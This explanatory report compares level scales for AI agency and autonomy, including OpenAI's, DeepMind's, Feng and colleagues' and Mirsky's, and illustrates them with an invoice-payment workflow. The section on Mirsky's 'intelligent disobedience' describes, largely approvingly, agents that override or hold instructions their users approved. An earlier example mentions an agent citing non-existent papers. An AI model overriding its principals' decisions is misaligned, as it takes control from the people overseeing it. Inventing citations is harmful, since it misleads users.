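# Levels of AI agency for multi-agent workflow automation, and the evidence for them

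## Agents, workflows and levels: the basic ideas

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps. Companies, researchers and regulators sort such software into numbered levels, sometimes borrowing the idea from the levels car engineers use for self-driving. Chatbots that only answer questions usually sit near the bottom, and systems that would run a whole operation, or even an organisation, on their own sit near the top. A system is harder to place when several agents share the work, since they may differ in what they can do and how closely anyone watches them.

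### One invoice, four ways

Paying an invoice is a routine office job. When a supplier emails one for €4,200, someone in the accounts department has to check it against the purchase order, enter it in the accounting system and schedule the payment.

A clerk might paste the invoice into a chatbot and ask what to look for. The model flags a missing purchase-order number and a tax figure that looks wrong. The clerk still has to find the order, write to the supplier and make the entry.

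Or a programmer might write a fixed program that calls a model. The program saves the attachment, sends the text to the model with an instruction to extract the supplier, amount and due date, compares these with the purchase order, and puts any invoice above €5,000 in a manager's queue. The code determines the order of the steps, and the model is used only to read the invoice. An invoice that doesn't fit the expected pattern either stops the program or passes through undetected.

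A single agent gets a goal, such as preparing an invoice for payment, and tools, which are functions the model can call to search the company's email or use the order database and accounting system. If the order number is missing, the agent may look for it in the buyer's email, then write to the supplier if that fails. No programmer set the order of these steps in advance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop. The agent's history *h* holds the task and everything that has happened so far. The language model supplies a decision function π, which turns the history into an action, α = π(*h*). The environment returns an observation, the agent adds both to its history, and the loop repeats. Kim and colleagues count a system as one agent as long as one model runs one such loop, however many tools it calls and however often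 it reviews its own output.

In the fourth version, the invoice goes to an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a job, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. It might have one agent read the invoice, another match it with the purchase order and a third search for duplicates. The other agents generally do not see the full task, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) identifies as a weakness. If the orchestrator fails to assign the duplicate check, none of them is likely to notice. Agents can also exchange messages directly, without an orchestrator.

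A workflow is a series of linked tasks that produces a work result, whether code fixes the order of the tasks or a model chooses it along the way. In a multi-agent workflow, two or more agents divide the tasks and pass work or messages to each other. Some developers use "workflow" more narrowly. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system that follows a path a programmer wrote in code, and an agent as a system in which the model directs its own steps. Even these categories overlap somewhat, because Anthropic lists the orchestrator pattern as a workflow although a central model works out the subtasks as it goes.

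### Capability, agency, autonomy and permission

The four versions differ in several respects at once, and it helps to have a separate word for each.

Capability is what a system can do when nothing restricts it. An invoice agent that traces missing order numbers in a test account has that capability, even if the company that bought it uses it only to enter totals. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

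*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency from autonomy, which much of the literature treats as one thing. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out. "Intention" here means any impetus to action, so in practice an agent's agency depends on the range of actions its tools allow. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. In the paper's example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can only do calculations. But if it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of them unsupervised, its autonomy is high. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

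Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request as the user, and in a multi-agent workflow that is often another agent. The orchestrator is then the user of the agent that matches invoices to orders. The matching agent might check with the orchestrator at every step, and so have very little autonomy, even though no human sees the invoice.

Permission is what an organisation authorises a system to do, which may be less than it can do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, compare this to an employee who can do a task alone but must still seek approval first. An organisation may limit a system because of the possible damage, more than because of any lack of skill. Zheng and colleagues regard a coding agent's change to a source-code repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process.

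Other authors use the same words differently. In Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, the manual for a library of agent-building software, "agency" means how much the model's output influences the flow of the program. At the lowest level the output has no influence, at a slightly higher level it chooses between two branches of code, and at the highest level one agentic workflow can start another. Extra tools do not raise a system's level on this scale, though they would increase its agency in the sense that Feng and colleagues use. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) is concerned with self-direction, meaning whether a system acts when nothing prompts it. To earn the higher ratings for idle periods, a system must continue to act after someone removes every trigger, including schedules. A calculator agent that only responds to incoming sums would do nothing and fail this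 test, even though it is autonomous in the other sense.

### The disputed word "agent"

There is no standard definition of "agent" either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from September 2026, compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The fixed invoice program could count as an agent under OpenAI's definition, because it does the job on the company's behalf, but not under Anthropic's, because code directs every step. The survey also cites a 2026 article that characterises agents as autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. Taken literally, this would exclude the single invoice agent, which has no other agent to communicate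 with.

People disagreed about what "agent" means before language models existed. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word in AI to a 1973 paper and quotes a 1999 textbook whose author was surprised to find "no universally accepted definition of the term agent". The word is now used more widely. Lassiter and Bent point out that people apply it to a system that calls tools, to one that pursues an objective over many steps and to one that adapts its behaviour over time, although each needs a different kind of test. The confusion also affects users. In a study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

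"Agentic AI" has no settled definition either. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compares the features that existing definitions mention most often in its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post on that work, the term generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods. Zheng and colleagues apply it to applications with one or more agents. The single invoice agent therefore counts as agentic AI in ExxonMobil's usage, but generally not in the OECD's. Singapore's governance framework, as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), covers systems that plan over multiple steps "using AI agents", but it still lacks a generally acceptable account of what an agent is.

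Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree. They build on Bent's notion of "agenticness", the degree to which a system shows the characteristics people associate with agents, and examine it along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Level scales also grade agency by degree, but most reduce it to a single number.

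### What a level scale is, and why people want one

A level scale sorts systems into numbered steps from less to more of some property, such as what a system can achieve or how little its user has to do. Software engineers have long used such scales, called maturity models. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a maturity model describes a path of development in levels and places something on it, often an organisation. The paper's own model places one released version of an agent.

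The numbers normally form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the size of the steps between them. The distance between levels 3 and 4 may be larger or smaller than the distance between levels 1 and 2, which makes averages doubtful. Presgraves rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions and averages the results, which gives the agent Manus 2.43 and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.29 while working on a task. The difference of 0.14 may mean nothing because, as Presgraves warns, such averages assume equal gaps between levels and equal weight for every dimension, and neither assumption has been shown to hold.

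One use of levels is to track the field's progress, as OpenAI does with five levels that run from chatbots to organisations. Another is to help developers choose how much a product should involve its user. Feng and colleagues designed their levels for this purpose and named them after the role left to the user, from operator to observer.

Managers want levels so they can set oversight. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) proposes that enterprises use five levels rather than simply allowing or forbidding agents. In the invoice example, a system at L0 may summarise the invoice but change nothing. At L1 it drafts a recommendation, and at L2 it fills in the payment for a person to approve. At L3 it may carry out reversible or low-risk steps on its own, within a policy and a budget. L4 covers high-impact work, which might include releasing large payments. It requires the enterprise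 to accept the risk explicitly, monitor continuously and have a strong means of undoing mistakes. Zheng and colleagues argue that without shared definitions like these, organisations struggle to reason consistently about oversight, acceptable risk and accountability.

Levels could also determine which agents a law covers. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds that no major treaty or statute yet contains a widely used, binding definition of agentic AI, and warns against setting the threshold too high. If regulators define agentic AI as Level 4 or 5, they create a safe harbour for Level 3 agents, which already use tools and carry out multi-step plans. A developer whose product is near that boundary would have a strong incentive to argue that it is Level 3.

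### Three questions for the evidence

When an approval or a legal duty depends on a system's level, the level has to measure something real. Whether raters agree on a system's level, whether the levels come in a fixed order, and whether a level predicts anything that matters all help show if it does.

Rater agreement is how often independent assessors give the same system the same level, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because if nearly all systems belong at level 2, two assessors who always write "2" will agree without examining any system. Zheng and colleagues make consistency between reviewers a design principle for their levels, reasoning that an assessment may inform a decision to deploy. Presgraves's published ratings fall far short of this principle because they all come from a single rater, who also developed the system with the highest scores.

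Suppose, in the invoice example, that the fixed program pays small bills overnight unsupervised, while the agent handles odd cases far better but submits every payment for approval. The program then has more autonomy but less capability than the agent, so it is not obvious which should rank higher on a scale that combines both qualities.

Even if assessors agreed perfectly on how many agents a workflow contains, the count might not predict how many invoices it pays twice. To test whether levels predict outcomes, researchers have to compare them with results such as completed work, errors or cost. Naik and colleagues describe something close to this for CLEAR, a method that combines cost, speed, reliability and other measures into one score without assigning levels. The score had a correlation of 0.83 with readiness ratings from 15 enterprise deployment leads, where 1 would be a perfect match,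 while accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.41. This is a real test, but it is small and compares the score with expert opinion rather than with failures in service.

A level scale is validated when tests have shown that people apply it consistently, that it measures what it is meant to measure, and that it predicts outcomes that matter. Naik and colleagues say their levels are not yet validated and propose a study.

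Other researchers call their scales "descriptive", a word they use in two senses. Feng and colleagues describe their examples as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that they sketch how an agent might behave at each level without recommending any one design. Presgraves calls the Autonomous Agency Scale a "structured descriptive framework" in contrast to a fully validated instrument, acknowledging that the testing remains to be done. A scale can be descriptive in one sense without the other, since researchers could thoroughly test a scale that recommends nothing, and a company could make an untested scale compulsory.

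People who later adopt the scale need not use it in this modest sense. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that outside bodies could issue certificates stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Levels that began as sketches would then set limits on agents, and a developer refused a certificate by one body would want to know whether another would have assigned the same level.

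## Levels that grade what a system can achieve

OpenAI presented five levels of AI to its employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made them public two days later, with details from a company spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels to track progress towards software that outperforms people, and OpenAI planned to share them with investors and others outside the company. It considered the scale a work in progress and might adjust it after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

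At the meeting, executives placed OpenAI at level 1 and on the verge of level 2. They also demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that OpenAI believed showed some new skills resembling human reasoning.

### Five levels, several wordings

Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each level in a few words. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats those definitions, but Bloomberg's own article describes some of the levels differently.

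| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user |
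| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

Outlets that summarised Bloomberg's report gave their own versions of the levels. Quartz describes level 4 as AI that helps to develop inventions, while The Decoder describes it as AI that makes them.

A system's level can depend on how the level is worded. An agent that prepares one invoice in two minutes meets the document's definition of level 3 because it can take actions, but it doesn't meet Bloomberg's, which requires several days. "Several days" could mean the time the agent is active or the time a person would need to do the same work. An agent that writes to a supplier on Monday and finishes the job when the reply arrives on Thursday is active for days, but may do only a few minutes' work. Another agent might do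 in an hour what would take a clerk a week. At level 4, a program that finds relevant patents for an engineer aids in invention without inventing anything itself.

### Missing thresholds

To place a system on the scale, an assessor needs to know which tasks it must do, how often it must succeed and who judges the results. Level 2 comes closest to a testable definition because it names a comparison group, people with doctorates. But it leaves out which problems the system must solve and what subject the doctorate is in. The subject matters because someone with a doctorate in chemistry may be poor at basic bookkeeping. It is also unclear whether the system may use tools when the person may not. Level 3 has no required success rate, so an agent that gets 40 of 100 invoices wrong could still qualify because it took actions on all of them.

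OpenAI does not appear to have published fuller criteria since. In July 2024, its own executives did the judging. Axios welcomed the attempt to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but suspected companies might be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another".

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets more exact thresholds by attaching numerical conditions to its levels. One condition for AAI-1, the second-lowest level, is that a system uses at least three tools and succeeds at least 60% of the time when circumstances change slightly. The fixed invoice program would probably belong at AAI-0, the level for scripted automation that fails after minor changes. Two assessors with the same test results should agree on such a level. But 60% may not be the right figure, and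 a company that pays invoices would want a much higher one.

### The work of an organisation

Level 5 requires a system to do the work of an organisation, whether it uses one agent or many. A single agent that did everything a bookkeeping firm does would qualify, but an orchestrator with 50 agents that read, match and check invoices would not, because together they do only part of the work of an accounts department. For AAI-3, the Kardashev-style scale requires a system to show a reliable benefit from coordination, which it cannot do merely by having more agents.

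Level 5 has no threshold either. Its definition covers every organisation from a two-person firm to a hospital. It is also unclear how much people may still do. Suppose agents handle all the bookkeeping firm's daily work, while its owner finds the clients, signs the accounts and answers to the tax authority. Assessors could disagree about whether the system does the work of the organisation or only that of its staff. A fair test might be to let the system run the whole business for a year and compare its errors, costs and lost clients with those of similar firms.

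### AGI and the five levels

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The day after Bloomberg's report, Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI appears nowhere on the scale, and asked whether OpenAI would claim it at level 5, at level 4 or at some further level. The Decoder equated the charter's definition with level 5. The question mattered commercially at the time because OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point.

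OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the levels as a way around the question of whether a system is AGI. In a January 2025 interview, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes, Altman said that some people would call each of the five levels AGI, and hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding on where we are". Altman had already argued for levels over a yes-or-no question in November 2024, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). But in the January interview Altman also cited the ARC-AGI challenge, a reasoning test on which an OpenAI model had scored 87.5%, above the pass mark of 85%. The "Reasoners" level has no pass mark against which anyone could check a result. By August 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term".

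OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company made no official declaration. When asked whether it was making one, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, treats the "AGI era" remark as a claim about how people may later see the period rather than the result of a measurement.

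Brockman's reported remarks concern AGI, not the five levels, but the launch material gives some idea of where Astra would fall. In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court, which meets the document's definition of level 3. Astra also helped to improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers, so it reaches level 4 too if aiding a mathematical discovery counts as aiding in invention. None of these examples amounts to the work of an organisation, so they don't establish AGI if AGI means level 5, as The Decoder assumed.

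OpenAI now discusses progress in other terms. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is continuous, so any steps would have to be set by agreement. OpenAI also measures how much of its own research its agents can do, as part of its work on an "automated research intern".

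### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a different scale eight months before OpenAI's meeting. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it works, and should cover both how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. It should include mental skills such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, but need not include physical ones. A system should qualify by demonstrating its abilities, even if it is not deployed, because legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life. Finally, the definition should mark stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

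The scale has two axes. Performance compares the system with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Performance has five levels, plus a level 0 for systems without AI, such as calculator software.

| Level | Performance required | An example at a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
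| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A general system gets the level it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 for general systems. The chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most other tasks, including mathematics. The researchers revised the paper in September 2025 and renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings. Those ratings don't show what level the models of 2026 would reach.

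They also matched OpenAI's charter definition of AGI with level 4 on their scale, Exceptional, whereas The Decoder had matched it with level 5 on OpenAI's scale. On DeepMind's scale, a claim that Astra meets the charter's definition would therefore imply that it outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Fried mentions record results on several scientific evaluations, but a model can set a record by beating earlier results without outperforming skilled adults.

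### What a percentile can settle

A tester can apply percentile levels by comparing a system with a sample of people. Suppose 200 accounts clerks and an invoice system each prepare the same 100 invoices, and the system makes fewer errors than 184 of the clerks. It has outperformed 92% of them, which makes it Expert at this task. But if the tester drew the clerks at random, the system might beat anywhere from about 87% to 95% of all such clerks, so it could be only Competent. The top levels are even harder to test, because only two of the 200 clerks make up the top 1%, and no sample can show that a system outperforms every human.

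The level also depends on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. For invoices, the tester could recruit qualified accountants or anyone who has worked in an accounts department. The same system could be rated Competent against one group and Expert against the other. The tester also has to decide whether to rank the recruits by errors, speed or both.

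Generality raises larger problems, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They expect the share to be very high but decline to set a figure such as 90%, and they do not propose a benchmark. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, since a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

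An audit of AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), gives the scale high marks for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but only partial marks for its percentiles, because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It also finds no established procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Lassiter and Bent report another criticism, that the scale classifies systems only as narrow or general. An agent that handles invoices, payroll and tax returns doesn't clearly fit either category. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes several levels of generality instead.

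A good test result may overstate what users get. Morris and colleagues estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 is Expert in principle but may be only Competent in practice, because most people struggle to write prompts that get its best results. An invoice system could also perform worse in use than in tests if staff give it vague instructions.

### From levels to profiles

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed framework for grading systems, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, call the earlier levels a first step and divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several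 of these.

Testers would give a system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should be private, so that the system has not seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the testers would work out what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentiles instead of a level. If one system is stronger in memory and another in planning, their profiles show this without ranking either system above the other.

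Burnell and colleagues also propose changing the comparison group from adults skilled at the task to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system at the 90th percentile in the new framework is therefore not necessarily Expert on the old scale. It might reason better than 90% of the sample but still handle a difficult invoice worse than a typical accounts clerk.

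For multi-agent workflows, the most relevant recommendation is to test the system as a whole, including its tools and any calls to other AI systems. An orchestrator and its three invoice agents would share one profile, and the number of agents would matter only if it affected their results. One drawback, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model would seem more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events measures how well a system searches if it can look the events up online.

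So far the framework is mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to help build the missing tests. Researchers have not yet established how the faculties relate to performance at real work. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long, multi-step tasks, but they also want anyone who deploys a system to test it on the actual workflow.

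### Autonomy as a separate list

The DeepMind paper that defines five performance levels also has a separate list of six autonomy levels, named mostly after the role the AI plays. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor parts of a task that the person fully controls. At level 2 it is a consultant, with a substantial role, but it acts only when someone calls on it. At level 3 it is a collaborator and an equal partner. At level 4 it is an expert that leads while people guide it or do parts of the work. At level 5, "AI as an Agent", it is fully autonomous. Axios remarked in 2024 that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's five levels mention AI that acts without human direction, which is true of DeepMind's performance levels but not of its autonomy levels.

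Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels without requiring anyone to use them. A company could own an invoice system that outperforms 99% of clerks and still consult it only about doubtful cases. The paper pairs capability levels with autonomy levels, suggesting, for example, that full autonomy is likely to work only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. The researchers did not test these predictions.

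The same names mean different things on different scales. "Expert" is level 3 on DeepMind's performance scale and level 4 on its autonomy scale, and a system can reach one level without the other. "Agents" are level 3 on OpenAI's scale, which requires only that they take actions. At level 5 on DeepMind's autonomy scale, an agent must also act in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight, and know when to consult them. An invoice agent that submits every payment for approval could count as an agent on OpenAI's scale, but it would rank below level 5 on DeepMind's autonomy scale, however well it works.

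## Levels that grade who is in control

Several scales grade how much control people keep over a system instead of how well it performs. Some grade how much control the user has while the system works, and others how much the programmer had in deciding beforehand what it could do.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade how much control the user has. They illustrate all five levels with the same request, in which a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent is also the same at every level. Its model can operate a computer through the screen, and it has tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. The agent and the user share the computer.

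At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and keeps control throughout. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and code completions when the user writes code to chart a dataset. It acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide up the tasks. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time, for instance if the agent keeps repeating a search or cites papers that don't exist.

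At level 3, the user is a consultant, who leaves the planning and most of the work to the agent but contributes knowledge and preferences. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent rewrites its plan. The user can pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may not be able to take over or edit the agent's text. In that case, the user has to send comments and wait for a new version.

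At level 4, where the user is an approver, the agent shows its plan but no longer asks for comments on it. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval, such as any involving a login screen. The agent chooses its own sources and datasets, and stops only when it can't continue alone, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Before it writes the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm, whereas at level 3 it might have asked what the user wanted.

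At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles without asking for help. The user can read a log of its activity but can't redirect the work, and can stop the agent only with an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues also list the controls that a product must offer at each level. They assign levels to some products based on the products' public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

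| Level | Controls the product must offer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Planning by the user; a request or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3. Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond approval | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
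| 4. Approver | Approval of consequential actions; conditions that the user can set | Manus, Devin |
| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Products may combine features from different levels. Suppose an invoice agent asks for approval only when a payment exceeds €5,000, but lets the clerk edit its work or take over at any time. The rare approval requests suggest level 4, but the clerk's ability to take over suggests level 2. An assessor would have to decide which feature counts for more.

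Some arrangements don't clearly fit any of the five roles. Lassiter and Bent describe an OECD scale with four levels, in which a system may only recommend, act once a person approves, act unless a person steps in, or act with no human involvement. An invoice agent at the third level might announce a payment at noon and send it at five unless a clerk objects. The clerk can stop one payment without switching off the whole agent, which an observer can't do, but isn't an approver, because the agent doesn't wait for an answer.

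Lassiter and Bent also report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although Feng and colleagues place two systems at level 5. They may be defining full autonomy differently. The observer of a level 5 system still has a log and an off switch, so someone who takes full autonomy to mean no oversight at all would not count such a system.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues conclude from their example that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because a developer could build any of the five versions with the same model, tools and environment. Even a weak agent can work alone if the task is simple and well defined.

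Feng and colleagues argue that strong capabilities are useful at every autonomy level, including the low ones. A level 3 agent, for instance, has to judge when to consult its user and what that user is likely to know. This adds to the DeepMind view that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels.

The argument works better for lowering autonomy than for raising it. Developers can nearly always lower an agent's autonomy by adding approval steps. Removing those steps from a weak agent raises its autonomy, because Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how developers designed the agent to operate. But the agent may then pay the wrong supplier without anyone noticing. A company that buys a level 5 agent therefore knows that the agent won't ask for help, but not whether it can do the work without help.

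Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. Their proposed test would set an agent's level by how little help it needs to reach a chosen success rate, so a better model could raise an agent's level even if its design stayed the same.

Feng and colleagues don't regard higher levels as better. Level 1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences and users need to exercise expert judgement, and level 2 can help people keep skills that they would lose if the agent did everything. At level 5 the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps. They make exceptions for tasks so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse, and for closed environments where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

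The levels describe the role a product offers its users, but users may not actually perform that role. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve actions without reading them. A clerk who approves 300 payments a day without checking them has the same role as one who checks each payment, but far less control over what the company pays.

### When the user is another agent

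Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as the user, so their roles can also describe how agents work together. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot asks a specialist medical agent for information. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent replies with a question, it doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it didn't start the exchange.

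A workflow can contain several levels at once, so a single level may not describe all of it. For example, if a clerk only approves the final payments, the orchestrator is at level 4. If the orchestrator directs every step of the agent that matches invoices to orders, that agent is at level 1.

Feng and colleagues expect some combinations of levels to work badly. If every agent is at level 1, all of them wait for an operator to assign tasks. If every agent is at level 5, they may communicate so little that people struggle to steer the system or find its faults. The researchers think a mix of levels, or many level 2 agents, is more likely to be useful. They give reasons for these predictions but don't test them.

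Giving a person's role to an agent may also change what the role achieves. A clerk who approves a payment may know something the invoice agent doesn't, such as what the supplier said on the phone that morning. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as the agents it supervises might make the same mistakes. The levels record that a person or an agent gives approval, but not whether the approver's judgement is independent.

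### Knowing when to hand back control

Feng and colleagues' agents ask for help when they meet a paywall or lack a password, obstacles that software can detect fairly easily. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes six levels, and one step requires the agent to notice that a situation exceeds its own limits, which is harder to detect.

The scale extends the levels for self-driving cars to other machines, with an example for each level. An L0 factory arm repeats its programmed motions even if a part is missing. An L1 grammar checker suggests corrections and waits for the user. An L2 robot vacuum cleaner handles a well-defined job but needs a person's help with new obstacles. An L3 surgical robot stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 warehouse robot works continuously inside a fence, though supervisors can override it.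 An L5 digital agronomist runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvests with no human oversight.

Unlike L2, L3 requires the agent to decide when to return control. An invoice program can stop at an empty order-number field because a programmer told it to. An L3 agent would also have to notice that a complete and correctly formatted invoice bills for work the company already paid for in March, and pass it to the clerk if it couldn't resolve the problem. A developer can't create this ability just by adding a button for the clerk. So at this step, autonomy depends on capability in a way that Feng and colleagues' design choice doesn't capture.

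Mirsky doesn't state how reliably the agent must recognise its limits. An agent that handed back every invoice would never miss a difficult case, but it wouldn't save the clerk any work. A test for L3 would need to count both the cases the agent wrongly kept and those it handed back for no reason. In the main definition, the surgical robot calls the surgeon, but a later summary requires only that a surgeon handle unexpected bleeding. A robot that never noticed the bleeding could meet the summary's condition if a surgeon was watching.

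People also have different powers at the same level number on the two scales. On Mirsky's scale, supervisors can still override an L4 robot, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale, a user may lose the means to take over at level 3. Mirsky's example of L4 is a warehouse robot that works alone all day but accepts new orders at any time. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the supervisors' freedom to step in would be a reason to place that robot lower.

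Control can also pass from the person to the agent. Mirsky's main interest is "intelligent disobedience", in which an agent refuses an instruction to serve the person's larger goal, much as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner in front of a car. The agent compares its standing objectives with the immediate instruction, infers how the person plans to carry it out, and checks for a conflict. If it finds one, it can propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction. At L3 it may take control from the person for a limited time.

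Feng and colleagues' roles don't cover this case. If a clerk approves a payment but the agent holds it because the supplier's bank details changed an hour ago, the clerk is still formally the approver, but the approval no longer determines whether the payment goes out. Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit an agent's ability to disobey to get past its safeguards, and therefore recommends clearly defined boundaries and ultimate control by the agent's designers.

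Disobedience also makes Mirsky's levels harder to apply. A guide dog shows L2 disobedience when it refuses to cross the road and L3 when it pulls its owner around an obstacle, so the same dog's level depends on what it does. The L1 grammar checker changes nothing without approval, but its disobedient version corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion, which is not L1 behaviour by the original definition.

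### How much of the program the model decides

*What are agents?*, a page in Hugging Face's smolagents manual, grades agency by how much the model influences the program and gives a line of simplified code for each level.

| Step | Code | In an invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `process_llm_output(llm_response)` | The program stores the model's summary and continues as it would have anyway |
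| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | The model sends the invoice either to payment or to a manager |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | The model chooses the order database and the number to look up |
| Multi-step agent | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | The model keeps working until it judges the invoice ready |
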